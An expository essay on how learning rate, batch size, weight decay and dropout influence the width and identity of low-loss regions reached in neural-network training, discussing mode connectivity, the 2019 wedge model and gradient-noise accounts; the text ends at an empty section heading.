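# How learning rate, batch size and regularisation determine which low-loss region neural-network training reaches

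## Loss, curvature and the paths between trained networks

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training searches for weight values that make the function fit a set of examples. In a large network, many different weight settings fit the examples about equally well. The person training the network controls the search mainly by choosing the learning rate, the batch size and the regularisation (devices that restrain the weights beyond what fitting the examples requires). These choices influence which solution training reaches, which matters because solutions that fit the training examples equally well can differ in their accuracy on new ones. Researchers disagree about how this influence works.

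The loss measures the misfit. For m training examples with inputs xᵢ and correct answers yᵢ it is an average,

L(θ) = (1/m) · Σ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ),

where θ stands for the list of all the weights and ℓ is the penalty for the network's prediction on one example. Treating L as a height above a space with one axis per weight gives the loss landscape. A low-loss region is a set of weight settings at which L is close to its minimum.

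### The update rule and its settings

Nearly all training uses some variant of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step the algorithm draws a random batch of B examples, computes the slope of their average loss with respect to every weight, and moves the weights a little way downhill:

θ ← θ − η · g, with g = (1/B) · Σ ∇ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ) over the batch.

The learning rate η sets the length of each step, and the batch size B sets how closely g approximates the slope of the full loss. The variance of the error in g falls roughly in proportion to 1/B. A larger learning rate magnifies this error, so the ratio η/B, called the noise scale, is a rough measure of the randomness in each step. Batch size also determines the number of steps in one pass through the data. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images, so one pass takes 391 steps at a batch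 size of 128 and seven at 8,192.

An L2 penalty adds the term (λ/2)·‖θ‖² to the loss, which penalises large weights. The slope of this term is λθ, so the update becomes θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − η · g, and every weight shrinks by the fraction ηλ at each step. Weight decay applies that shrinkage directly. For plain SGD the two are equivalent, but adaptive optimisers such as Adam divide each weight's slope by a running estimate of its usual size. They also divide the slope of an L2 penalty this way, so the penalty shrinks some weights by a larger fraction than others, while weight decay shrinks all of them by the same fraction. Dropout sets the outputs of a random selection of hidden units (the intermediate quantities between input and output) to zero at each training step, so the network has to fit the examples without relying on any particular unit.

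The settings interact, so an experiment that changes only the batch size may also change the size of the weights. With a learning rate of η = 0.1 and a weight decay coefficient of λ = 0.0005, weight decay alone would shrink the weights by about 2 per cent in one pass through CIFAR-10 at batch size 128, but by less than 0.05 per cent at 8,192. Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, trained the same image classifier at these two batch sizes. The large-batch run ended with smaller weights than the small-batch run when neither used weight decay, but with much larger weights when both did, because it had taken far fewer shrinking steps.

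### Why there are so many solutions

VGG-16, an image classifier common in this literature, has 14.7 million weights in its CIFAR-10 version. Even requiring exact values for all ten outputs on all 50,000 training images would place only 500,000 conditions on those weights. The conditions are nonlinear, so this count is a heuristic, but it suggests that solutions form very high-dimensional surfaces rather than isolated points.

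A second answer is symmetry, meaning changes to the weights that leave the network's function exactly the same. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys these symmetries and attributes much of the freedom to them. In a network with tanh units, for example, flipping the signs of all the weights entering and leaving a unit does not change the function, because the two flips cancel.

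Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and multiplies its input by each in turn. If its only training example has input 1 and target output 1, the loss is L = ½(ab − 1)². Every pair with ab = 1 gives zero loss, and these pairs form a curve.

### Sharpness and width

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. It records how quickly the slope changes as the weights move, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of mutually perpendicular directions. Sharpness is the largest of them. In the two-weight network the Hessian at any solution is

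[ b² 1 ; 1 a² ],

with eigenvalues 0 and a² + b². At (a, b) = (1, 1) the sharpness is 2; at (4, ¼) it is about 16. The zero eigenvalue belongs to the direction along the curve of solutions, in which the loss does not rise at all.

Width is the distance the weights can move before the loss rises by a stated amount. Close to a solution, a move of length r in a direction of curvature h raises the loss by about ½hr². For a permitted rise of 0.01, the width across the curve is therefore about 0.1 at (1, 1) and 0.035 at (4, ¼). Both points compute the same function, which matters a good deal for whether width predicts accuracy. Along the curve, the width is unlimited. A low-loss region can thus be narrow in one direction and very long in another, which is the idea behind the wedge model of 2019. Sharpness describes only the immediate neighbourhood of a point, whereas width covers a finite distance,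 so the two can disagree where the loss is no longer bowl-shaped.

Width also depends on how distance is measured. A move of 0.1 at right angles to a weight vector turns it by 5.7 degrees if its length is 1, but by only 0.6 degrees if its length is 10. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through them, so the overall size of the weights just before such a layer does not affect the output. For those weights, the angle is the meaningful distance. Li and colleagues showed that absolute distance can mislead. On the straight line between their small-batch and large-batch solutions, the large-batch one looked sharper without weight decay and the small-batch one looked sharper with it, because smaller weights look more sensitive to a move of fixed length.

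### Barriers and the curves around them

The simplest way to compare two trained networks is to mix their weights in varying proportions and measure the loss of each mixture. For weight settings θ₁ and θ₂, the loss barrier on the straight line is

max over t from 0 to 1 of L((1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂) − ½[L(θ₁) + L(θ₂)],

that is, the highest loss on the way minus the average loss of the two ends. Some authors subtract the correspondingly weighted average of the two end losses instead, as *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) does; with equally good ends the formulas coincide. Two solutions are linearly connected when the barrier is about zero, and a basin is a low-loss region whose solutions are all linearly connected to one another. "About zero" needs a threshold in practice. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, who worked with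 classification error in place of loss, accepted a rise of less than two percentage points.

Separately trained networks usually fail this test badly, but in 2018 two groups independently found that they pass a looser one. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained pairs of networks from different random starting weights and then looked for a low-loss curve between them. They used quadratic Bezier curves, which are smooth arcs. The two ends were fixed, and a single adjustable middle point, itself a complete set of weights, pulled the arc to one side. At each step they picked a random position on the curve, computed the loss of the network there, and moved the middle point to lower that loss. The training losses below include the L2 penalty.

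| Network and data | Either end | Worst point on the straight line | Worst point on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.018 | 0.657 | 0.024 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.04 | 2.57 | 0.04 |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 2.61 | 0.022 |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0.08 | 5.53 | 0.098 |

An untrained network spreads its guesses evenly, so its loss is about 2.3 on ten classes and 4.6 on a hundred. Some mixtures on the straight line between two good CIFAR networks are therefore worse than an untrained network, and a moderate detour avoids them. More than one such curve can join the same pair of networks. Two searches between the same VGG-16 networks ended with middle points 29.6 apart, when the ends themselves were 50 apart. The curves also pass through networks that predict differently from the ends, not just networks with different weights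 and the same predictions. Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of one end with those of a network less than halfway along the curve. This did as well as averaging the predictions of the two ends, which would not have been possible if the two networks made the same mistakes.

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, used a method from molecular physics to search for low-loss paths between trained networks. They placed a chain of intermediate networks between two solutions, reduced the loss of each by moving it at right angles to the chain, and added more networks where the loss along the chain was still high. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the average training loss doubled from 0.016 at the solutions to 0.032 at the worst point of the path, and test error rose from 8.5 to 8.9 per cent. They concluded that the solutions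 are best seen as points on one connected low-loss set, although for ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100 the loss rose from 0.04 to 0.30. Small networks kept visible barriers, which shrank as the networks grew wider and deeper. The search can only overestimate the lowest possible barrier, since it may miss a better path. The existence of a low-loss path is also no evidence that SGD would ever travel along it.

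Spare capacity helps because an extra hidden unit can maintain the output while another unit's weights change. In the two-weight network, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are both perfect solutions. The straight line between them passes through (0, 0), where the loss is ½. Every other path also reaches this loss, because a has to pass through zero, and the output is then zero whatever b is. Adding a second hidden unit with weights c and d, both initially 0, makes the network multiply its input by ab + cd and allows a zero-loss path from (1, 1) to (−1, −1). First, d rises to 1, which doesn't change the output because c is zero. Then b falls to 0 while c rises to 1, keeping the sum at 1. With b at 0, a can move to −1 without affecting the output. Finally, b falls to −1 while c returns to 0, and d is reset to 0. The loss is zero throughout, although the barrier on the straight line is still ½. Draxler and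 colleagues make the same argument with a small network that computes "exclusive or" (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). Two hidden units cannot exchange roles without causing an error, but they can if there is a third. The third unit takes over the first unit's role while the first moves into the second's, and the second then replaces the third.

### Undoing the order of the hidden units

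Hidden units exchanging roles also explains much of the barrier on the straight line between two trained networks. The hidden units of a layer have no natural order. If a layer computes σ(Wz + b), with σ acting on each unit separately, and the next layer multiplies the result by V, the units can be reordered with a permutation matrix P by replacing W with PW, b with Pb and V with VPᵀ. This leaves the function exactly the same, though the weights may move a long way. For example, suppose a network has two hidden units that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. With incoming weights 1 and −1 and outgoing weights 1 and 1, it computes the absolute value of x. Swapping the units changes the incoming weights to −1 and 1, and the network still computes the absolute value. Halfway between the two versions, both incoming weights are zero, so the output is zero for every x.

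Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, count about 10 to the power 55,109 such reorderings for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. Nothing makes two training runs settle on the same one. Entezari and colleagues had conjectured in 2021 that these differences in ordering fully explain the barriers, so that for wide enough networks, most SGD solutions would be linearly connected after a suitable reordering. *Git Re-Basin* gives practical methods of searching for that reordering. The fastest method takes one layer at a time and permutes the second network's units to bring its weights as close as possible to the first's, repeating until nothing improves. This takes seconds to minutes and needs no data.

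Matching removed the barrier between networks trained on MNIST and, for the first time, between two independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10. However, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) point out in *BUMP* that these ResNets were 16 to 32 times wider than the standard model and used one particular kind of normalisation. In their own ResNet-20 experiments, the barriers stayed large after matching at one and two times the standard width. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, matching cut the barrier by 67 per cent. Failing to remove a barrier doesn't prove that no reordering would remove it, since nobody can try them all. However, Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed solutions by hand that no reordering connects, so where linear connectivity appears, it reflects the solutions that training tends to reach as well as the architecture.

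Later work has extended the result and complicated its explanation. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, allowed more general transformations than reordering and obtained low or zero barriers between independently trained GPT-2 language models. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* reports that sufficiently wide networks need no reordering. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) separates a weak version of the conjecture, in which the reordering may differ for every pair of networks, from stronger ones. Matching networks two at a time supports only the weak version, because a single shared basin would require one reordering per network that works with all the others at once.

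### Width and identity

An optimiser setting could change the width of the region that training reaches or which connected family of solutions the network ends up in, and either can change without the other. For example, a lower learning rate might bring training to a narrower part of the same connected region, while two runs with identical settings but different random starting weights commonly end in regions of similar width separated by a barrier of higher loss.

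Whether two trained networks count as being in the same low-loss region depends on the test. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) describes the usual criterion for sharing a basin as whether loss stays low along the straight line between the networks. Independent runs mostly fail this test, but many wide networks pass it once their units are reordered. If any low-loss curve is allowed, nearly all trained networks are connected, including those that Gotmare, Keskar and colleagues trained with different batch sizes, optimisers and amounts of weight decay in *A Closer Look at Deep Learning Heuristics* (2018).

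There are four main accounts of how the settings influence which region training reaches. On the gradient-noise account, the randomness of steps taken with small batches and high learning rates shakes the weights out of narrow regions, much as heat would. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) therefore uses a temperature proportional to η/B, the ratio of learning rate to batch size. On the stability account, randomness is secondary, and gradient descent cannot settle where sharpness exceeds about 2/η because each step across the valley overshoots by more than the one before. On the weight-constraint account, weight decay and dropout matter most, because they make some solutions unreachable or unattractive whatever the step size. On the early-commitment account, a short opening stretch of training fixes which connected region the network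 ends up in. Frankle and colleagues found that this stretch was about 3 per cent of the run for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10.

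## The 2019 tunnel model and what it measured

The four accounts propose different mechanisms for the same observation. In *Large Scale Structure of Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, Fort and Jastrzebski (2019) varied the learning rate, batch size, L2 penalty and dropout rate of a small image classifier, and found that all four changed the width of the low-loss region around the trained network in a similar way. They presented this measurement alongside a geometrical model in which low-loss regions are long in most directions and short in a few. The model and the measurement support each other less than the paper's presentation suggests.

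### A landscape made of wedges

The model is based on earlier findings about real networks. Loss usually falls steadily along the straight line from the starting weights to the trained solution, which suggests that low-loss regions extend a long way in some directions. Training also works when the weights are restricted to a small random slice of the weight space. Low-loss curves connect independently trained networks, even though the straight line between them crosses a high-loss barrier. Fort and Jastrzebski looked for a simple landscape with all of these properties and did not try to derive it from how networks work.

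In the 2019 tunnel model, each low-loss region is a box, called a wedge, in the D-dimensional space of weights. A wedge extends without limit along n of the axes and only a short distance along the remaining s = D − n, where s is small compared with D. There is one wedge for every choice of n axes, and all of them pass through the origin, where every weight is zero.

The toy loss of a weight setting is its distance from the nearest wedge. Since the quickest way onto a wedge is to set the smallest weights to zero, the calculation needs no list of wedges. It sorts the weights by absolute value, takes the D − n smallest and computes their length:

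L_toy = √(sum of the squares of the D − n smallest weights).

With D = 5 and n = 3, there are ten wedges. In the setting (3, −0.2, 1, 0.1, −2), the two weights closest to zero are 0.1 and −0.2, so the loss is √(0.01 + 0.04), or about 0.22. Any setting with at least two zeros has a loss of 0.

Two such settings are A = (3, 0, 1, 0, −2) and B = (0, 2, 0, 1, 2). Along the straight line from A to B, the loss is 0.5 at the midpoint, (1.5, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0), and peaks at 0.79 three-quarters of the way to B. Another path avoids this barrier. First, the first and third weights of A shrink to zero, giving (0, 0, 0, 0, −2). The fifth weight then moves from −2 to 2, giving (0, 0, 0, 0, 2), and finally the second and fourth weights grow until they reach their values in B. The loss stays at 0 because at least two weights are zero throughout.

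This detour passes through the origin, which is a perfect solution in the toy landscape. But a real network with all its weights at zero gives the same answer for every image, so real wedges cannot meet at the origin, and the toy landscape can resemble a real one only at some distance from it.

The wedges explain why training works in a small slice of the weight space. In a D-dimensional weight space, a flat slice of d dimensions generally meets a wedge of n dimensions when d is at least D − n, the number of short directions. In the five-weight example, a random plane almost always meets a given wedge, while a random line almost always misses it. Fort and Jastrzebski ran the toy version and found the expected threshold. They also trained a real convolutional network (one that passes small filters over an image) on Fashion MNIST, a set of small clothing images, and counted about 300 short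 directions at a solution, close to the threshold earlier work had found for training such a network in random slices.

Later work suggests that the count of 300 depends on the target loss and the starting point. In *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks*, Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021) found that the number of random directions needed rises as the target loss falls, and drops when training starts from a lower loss. They derived that, to reach the target loss, the number of random directions plus a measure of how large the low-loss region appears from the starting point must exceed the total number of weights.

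### Why a wedge looks like a tunnel

Random probing does not reveal the shape of a wedge. Suppose the weights lie on a wedge and then move a distance a in a random direction. In a space with very many dimensions, almost every random direction has about the same share of its length along the s short axes, so the weights end up about a√(s/D) from the wedge. This distance is also the toy loss, as long as the same s weights remain the smallest. The loss therefore rises at nearly the same rate in almost every random direction, as it would from the bottom of a round well, even though the wedge extends without limit along n of its axes.

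The well forms a tube as it extends outwards from the origin, which Fort and Jastrzebski call a radial tunnel. To look for tunnels in real networks, they trained three copies of a CIFAR-10 classifier from different starting weights and plotted the training loss around each at four stages of training. The weights moved further from the origin during training. At each stage, the three copies lay in separate low-loss patches, roughly at right angles to one another as seen from the origin, and the straight lines between them crossed regions of high loss. The patches from successive stages lined up to form three tunnels.

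The paper also uses "tunnel" for a low-loss path joining two solutions. In their reply to referees for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, the authors had to distinguish these paths from radial tunnels, which they said a two-dimensional cut through the landscape would show. The width measurements apply only to radial tunnels.

### Paths and surfaces between solutions

Fort and Jastrzebski searched for low-loss paths with a simpler method than Garipov's curves or Draxler's chain of networks. They divided the straight line between two solutions into segments. From each division point, they reduced the training loss while letting the weights move only at right angles to the line, which stopped the point from sliding back to one of the ends. They then joined the resulting points with straight segments.

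These points' detours had similar directions within each half of the path, but the detours in the first half were nearly perpendicular to those in the second. Wedges would produce this pattern. In the toy landscape, the shortest way back to low loss from a mixture close to A is to set the second and fourth weights to zero, while from a mixture close to B it is to set the first and third weights to zero. The two corrections are perpendicular because they change different weights.

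A path between wedges should also be more confined in the middle. A's wedge is short along the second and fourth axes and B's along the first and third, so their intersection is short along all four. In general, if two wedges each have s short directions, their intersection has about 2s. Fort and Jastrzebski found more short directions midway between real solutions than at the solutions.

The 2019 paper extended the method to groups of m + 1 solutions by mixing all of them in various proportions, then reducing the loss of each mixture by moving only at right angles to the flat surface containing the solutions. It reports low-loss surfaces for values of m up to 10, or eleven solutions. The number of short directions in the middle grew with m, as the model implies, because each additional wedge adds its own restrictions. *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*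 (Benton, Maddox and colleagues, 2021) later constructed multi-dimensional low-loss surfaces joining many independently trained networks, so the evidence for such surfaces does not come from the 2019 experiments alone.

Fort and Jastrzebski interpreted each wedge as a particular family of functions. As evidence, they showed that the predicted labels along a connecting path changed linearly up to the middle and then stayed constant. This supports the interpretation only loosely. If each wedge stood for a single function, the predictions should stay constant along the first wedge and change at the crossing, but they changed all the way to the crossing. In the caption, they describe each wedge as representing "a particular function", which is a stronger claim than the plotted result supports.

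Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) provided better evidence on predictions in a follow-up, *Deep Ensembles*. They called the earlier results on functions along tunnels preliminary and directly measured how often pairs of networks assign different labels to the same image. Successive snapshots of one training run mostly agreed. Networks trained from different starting weights disagreed far more, although their accuracy was similar. They also generated variants of a trained network in four ways, including dropout and random changes to its weights, and the variants' predictions stayed close to the original's. Different starting weights therefore lead to different functions under identical settings, and sampling near one solution does not reproduce that variety.

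### Averaging weights at high learning rates

Fort and Jastrzebski could test a practical consequence of the model using stochastic weight averaging, a technique that saves several snapshots of the weights during a run and averages them into one network. Using this network takes less compute than using an ensemble, which runs every snapshot and averages their predictions. In the version they examined, the learning rate rises and falls in cycles. The weights move a long way while the rate is high and settle while it is low, and the algorithm saves a snapshot at the end of each cycle.

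In the wedge model, averaging the snapshots' weights should work as long as the snapshots lie on one wedge. In the toy example, A and (1, 0, 2, 0, −1) lie on the same wedge and their average also has zero loss, but the average of A and B does not. The paper therefore predicted that averaging would fail if the highest learning rate in the cycle was large enough to move the weights to another wedge between snapshots. In its CIFAR-10 experiment, the averaged network did well when the maximum rate was low, but when the rate was high, the average fell in a region of high loss and performed worse than a single snapshot. Averaging the snapshots' predictions does not require low loss between them, so the paper suggested that high-rate cycles could still supply varied members for an ensemble.

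A high enough learning rate seems to break linear connectivity between snapshots of one run. This is the closest the paper comes to showing that a setting affects which region a network reaches, rather than how wide that region is. However, the snapshots may still have been in the same region, because averaging can also fail within a single region if it is curved. In the two-weight network with loss ½(ab − 1)², for example, (4, ¼) and (¼, 4) lie on the same curve of solutions, but their average, (2.125, 2.125), has a loss of about 6.2. The toy model's wedges are flat, so a high-loss average there does mean the snapshots are on different wedges, but real low-loss regions don't have to be flat.

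In a report that NeurIPS (2019) published with the paper, one referee worried that a descriptive model like this can overfit the observations that inspired it. The surfaces joining many solutions and the failure of averaging partly answer this concern, since the paper presents both as new predictions. The referee knew of these results but still found them less interesting than the original discovery that low-loss curves avoid the barriers on straight lines. That seems a fair judgement of the model, but it does not apply to the width measurement, which the model does not predict. Every wedge in the toy landscape has the same width, so no hyperparameter setting could steer training towards a wider one.

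### The effect of the settings on width

The network in the main experiments had three convolutional layers with 16, 32 and 32 channels, 3×3 filters and tanh units. It had about 14,000 weights before the output layer, roughly a thousandth as many as VGG-16. In *Deep Ensembles*, a network with the same numbers of channels reached 64 per cent test accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 90 per cent for ResNet-20. Fort and Jastrzebski trained their network with Adam at a constant learning rate, then measured the angular width of the tunnel, which they describe as the distance the weights can move from a solution before reaching high loss.

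| Change in setting | Effect on tunnel | Form of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate | Wider | Plot |
| Larger batch | Narrower | Statement in the text |
| Stronger L2 penalty | Wider, until the penalty is too strong | Plot |
| More dropout | Wider, until the rate is too high | Plot |

The text gives the direction in which each setting changes the tunnel's width, but no numerical widths. The evidence on batch size consists of only one sentence. The introduction also lists the number of units per layer among the settings that widen the tunnel, but the measurements section does not mention it. The authors say they repeated their experiments with other architectures, with a different type of unit and on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-100, but they do not show those results. One referee recommended publication but was still unclear about how the plots were produced.

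Fort and Jastrzebski do not explain why the effects of L2 and dropout eventually disappear. A heavily regularised network may no longer fit the training data well. Its loss at the solution would then start closer to the level that counts as high, so even a small change to the weights would reach it.

The use of Adam makes it harder to tell which mechanism explains the results. The paper refers to the tunnel "that SGD selects", but Adam rescales the step for each weight, so neither the noise scale η/B nor the stability limit of 2/η applies directly. Raising the learning rate also makes the steps both longer and more random, so the learning-rate result fits both the gradient-noise account and the stability account. The L2 and dropout results would also fit the weight-constraint account, if the widths are comparable across runs.

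### What the widths can and cannot establish

Weight size complicates that comparison. In the toy landscape, moving A's second weight from 0 to 0.5 raises the loss to 0.5 and turns the weight vector by 7.6 degrees. Doubling all of A's weights first reduces the turn to 3.8 degrees, although the wedge and its absolute width stay the same. An L2 penalty shrinks the weights, so it could increase the tunnel's measured angular width even if training reaches the same region.

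The paper doesn't make clear how serious this is, because it calls the width angular and then describes it as a distance. An angle would suit a network with normalisation layers, but the description of this network mentions none. In a tanh network without them, shrinking the weights changes the outputs, so neither an angle nor an absolute distance would completely remove the influence of weight size. Reporting the length of the weight vector beside each width would have helped.

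This objection applies less to the learning-rate result. Weights tend to grow during training, which Fort and colleagues attribute to the type of loss used for classification. Larger steps would probably make the weights grow more in the same amount of training, which would make the tunnel narrower in angle. Fort and Jastrzebski found a wider tunnel, so weight size alone is unlikely to explain the effect.

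Li and colleagues used a different method to compare the widths of a small-batch and a large-batch solution. When they scaled their random perturbations in proportion to the size of each filter's weights, most of the apparent difference in width disappeared, but the small-batch solution remained somewhat wider. The network was trained with SGD and had normalisation layers, which make this scaling appropriate. A modest effect of batch size on width therefore seems credible.

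It is also not entirely clear what makes a tunnel wider. If random probes determine the width, as the paper's description suggests, then in the toy landscape the loss reaches a level c at a distance of about c√(D/s). A region can therefore look wider because it has fewer short directions, and in a real network also because the loss rises less steeply along each of them. Sharpness measures only the steepest direction, so it could stay the same while the tunnel widened. This matters when comparing the 2019 result with work on the edge of stability, which tracks sharpness.

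Fort and Jastrzebski acknowledged that "these observations do not directly confirm our model", but they still concluded that the learning rate and other regularisers lead training to explore different parts of the landscape. That is a claim about location, whereas their experiment compared widths. Their illustration shows three separate tunnels, but these came from three different starting points, so they do not show that changing a setting changes the location. To show that, researchers would need to train networks from the same starting weights with only one setting changed, then search for barriers between them, as in later tests of connectivity.

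## The view that gradient noise favours wide regions

On the gradient-noise account, the noise scale η/B, the ratio of learning rate to batch size, acts as a temperature. If the weights fluctuate for long enough, they spend more time in regions of greater volume, so a higher learning rate or a smaller batch should lead training to wider low-loss regions.

Gradient noise could favour wide regions by carrying the weights over a loss barrier into a different region, or by pushing them along a connected low-loss set towards its flatter parts. The early experiments did not distinguish between these possibilities. The later theory mostly concerns movement along a connected set.

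### The large-batch experiments

Large batches let many processors share the work of each step, but networks trained with them often did worse on new data. To find out why, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, trained six networks with Adam. They trained each network both with batches of 256 examples and with batches containing 10 per cent of the training set (5,000 images for CIFAR-10). They continued each run until the loss stopped improving and repeated it from five sets of starting weights. Average training accuracy was above 98 per cent in every case.

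They searched a small box around each solution for the highest loss they could find, letting each weight w move by up to 0.001 × (1 + |w|), and expressed the rise in loss as a percentage of one plus the loss at the solution. They used this measure because finding the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian took too much computation.

| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Rise in the box, small batch | Rise in the box, large batch |
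|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 29.9 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 12.8 | 422 |

The small-batch solutions were also 3 to 10 times further from the starting weights than the large-batch ones. Around the large-batch solutions, the loss rose steeply in only a small share of directions, about 5 per cent in one example.

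Keskar and colleagues proposed that small-batch noise pushes the weights out of sharp regions until they reach a region flat enough that the noise no longer pushes them out. To test this, they saved a small-batch network after each of its first 100 passes through the data and trained each copy for another 100 passes with large batches. Copies saved early ended in sharp solutions, while those saved later ended in flatter and more accurate ones. This suggests that the weights stay in a flat region during large-batch training once they are there, but it does not show that noise brought them there.

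The differences in the table probably overstate the effect. Most weights in a trained network are far smaller than 1, so the box allows them nearly the same absolute movement whatever their size. All six networks had normalisation layers, so weight size may distort the test in the way Li, Xu and colleagues found.

Another objection is that large-batch runs make fewer updates. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) restates the noise hypothesis but explains the accuracy gap differently. According to a survey, *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), the gap came from the smaller number of updates and disappeared when large-batch runs had enough of them.

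### Learning rate over batch size

Keskar and colleagues varied only the batch size. Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017), in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*, argued that what matters is its ratio to the learning rate. Let C be the covariance of the gradients of single examples, a matrix that records how much they vary in each direction. Averaging over a batch reduces it to C/B, so one step adds a random displacement with covariance η²C/B. Covering a given stretch of a slope takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η, and the random displacement that builds up on the way has covariance proportional to ηC/B. In the limit of small steps, SGD follows the stochastic differential equation

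dθ = −∇L dt + √(η/B) · R dW, with RRᵀ = C,

where W is a continuous random walk. The learning rate and batch size enter only through their ratio. Multiplying both by the same factor should therefore leave the course of training unchanged when plotted against passes through the data.

In *Width of Minima Reached by Stochastic Gradient Descent*, a shorter, peer-reviewed version, Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2018) tested how far this holds. They started from a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 50 and multiplied both by the same factor, up to 15. With 45,000 training images, validation accuracy was 90.4 per cent at the original settings, 90.2 per cent at seven times those settings and 88.6 per cent at 15 times, where at least one run diverged. With 12,000 images, accuracy fell from 83.0 to 81.0 per cent at a factor of 11 and became erratic beyond that. The rule should fail at about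 this point, because the equation assumes small steps and batches that are small compared with the dataset.

They also measured curvature and found that sharpness fell as η/B rose in a four-layer network trained on Fashion MNIST, with learning rates from 0.005 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 25 to 1,000. In another test, they trained VGG-11, a smaller relative of VGG-16, on CIFAR-10 and cycled either the learning rate or the batch size between two values that differed by a factor of five.

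| Schedule | Sharpness | Training loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 19.5 | 0.056 | 88.2% |
| Learning rate in cycles | 11.0 | 0.054 | 90.2% |
| Batch size in cycles | 9.0 | 0.057 | 90.2% |

Cycling the batch size reduced sharpness at least as much as cycling the learning rate, which favours gradient noise over step length as the explanation. However, each schedule used a separately tuned learning rate, so the comparison does not fully separate the two.

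Comparisons along straight lines between trained networks best separate the noise account from the stability account. VGG-11 solutions looked equally wide when their learning rates differed by a factor of four but η/B was the same. In a ResNet-56, raising the batch size from 128 to 1,024 without changing the learning rate gave a sharper solution. A limit that depended on the learning rate alone would predict different widths in the first case and equal widths in the second. However, these were visual comparisons of absolute distances, and they share the problem with weight size.

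### Why noise prefers flatter places

A simple model shows where the preference comes from. Suppose that the loss depends on two weights as

V(x, y) = ½g(y)x²,

where g(y) is always positive. Every point with x = 0 has zero loss, so the low-loss set is a straight valley along y, and g(y) is the curvature of its walls. Now add noise of temperature T, meaning random pushes of equal strength in all directions, with variance 2T per unit of time. If the walls are steep, x settles into its random spread long before y changes much. At a given y, this spread has variance ⟨x²⟩ = T/g(y).

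The slope of the loss along the valley is ½g′(y)x². It is zero on the valley floor, but the noise keeps the weights slightly up the walls, where it is not zero. Averaging over the spread of x gives a mean force along the valley of

−½g′(y)⟨x²⟩ = −(T/2) · g′(y)/g(y).

This is the force that an effective potential V_eff(y) = (T/2) ln g(y) would produce. It pushes the weights towards the flatter part of the valley, even though the loss is the same everywhere along the valley floor.

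*Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab, 2025) uses this model but gives the potential as T ln g(y), because its expression for the force omits the factor of ½. The equilibrium distribution confirms that the potential should be (T/2) ln g(y). The probability of finding the weights at (x, y) is proportional to exp(−V/T), and integrating over x gives a probability for y proportional to 1/√g(y), which equals exp(−V_eff/T) for this potential. The paper's experiments do not depend on the factor.

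With many stiff directions, each of curvature hᵢ, the effects add up, and the noisy process favours low values of

F = L + (T/2) · Σ ln hᵢ.

Physicists call such a quantity a free energy, and a force that comes from random motion in this way an entropic force. Small differences in curvature matter because their effects multiply across many directions. Suppose regions A and B have equal loss and 100 stiff directions each, and each direction is 10 per cent more curved in B. The weights are then 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, times as likely to be in A as in B. With the potential as printed, the factor would be 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000.

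If the loss in A is 0.01 higher than in B, the ratio becomes 117 · exp(−0.01/T), which exceeds 1 only if T is above about 0.0021. At T = 0.004, A is about ten times more likely than B. Quadrupling the batch size at the same learning rate lowers T to 0.001, and B is then about 190 times more likely than A. Changing the noise scale can therefore change which region is more likely.

When the losses are equal, though, the factor of 117 is the same at every temperature, and the noise scale affects only how quickly training reaches that ratio. In this model, a training setting can change which region is more likely in the end only when the flatter region has the higher loss.

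Jastrzębski and colleagues derived the same comparison between two regions, but the exponent they print is a quarter of the one that follows from their equation. They described the assumptions behind the comparison as too restrictive for practical training. One assumption is that the process runs long enough to cross between the regions many times. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, note that the number of steps needed to leave a basin should generally grow exponentially with 1/η. If a high barrier separates A from B, the factor of 117 gives the odds after unlimited training and is of little use for predicting the result of a run of 200 passes.

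### Noise that follows the curvature

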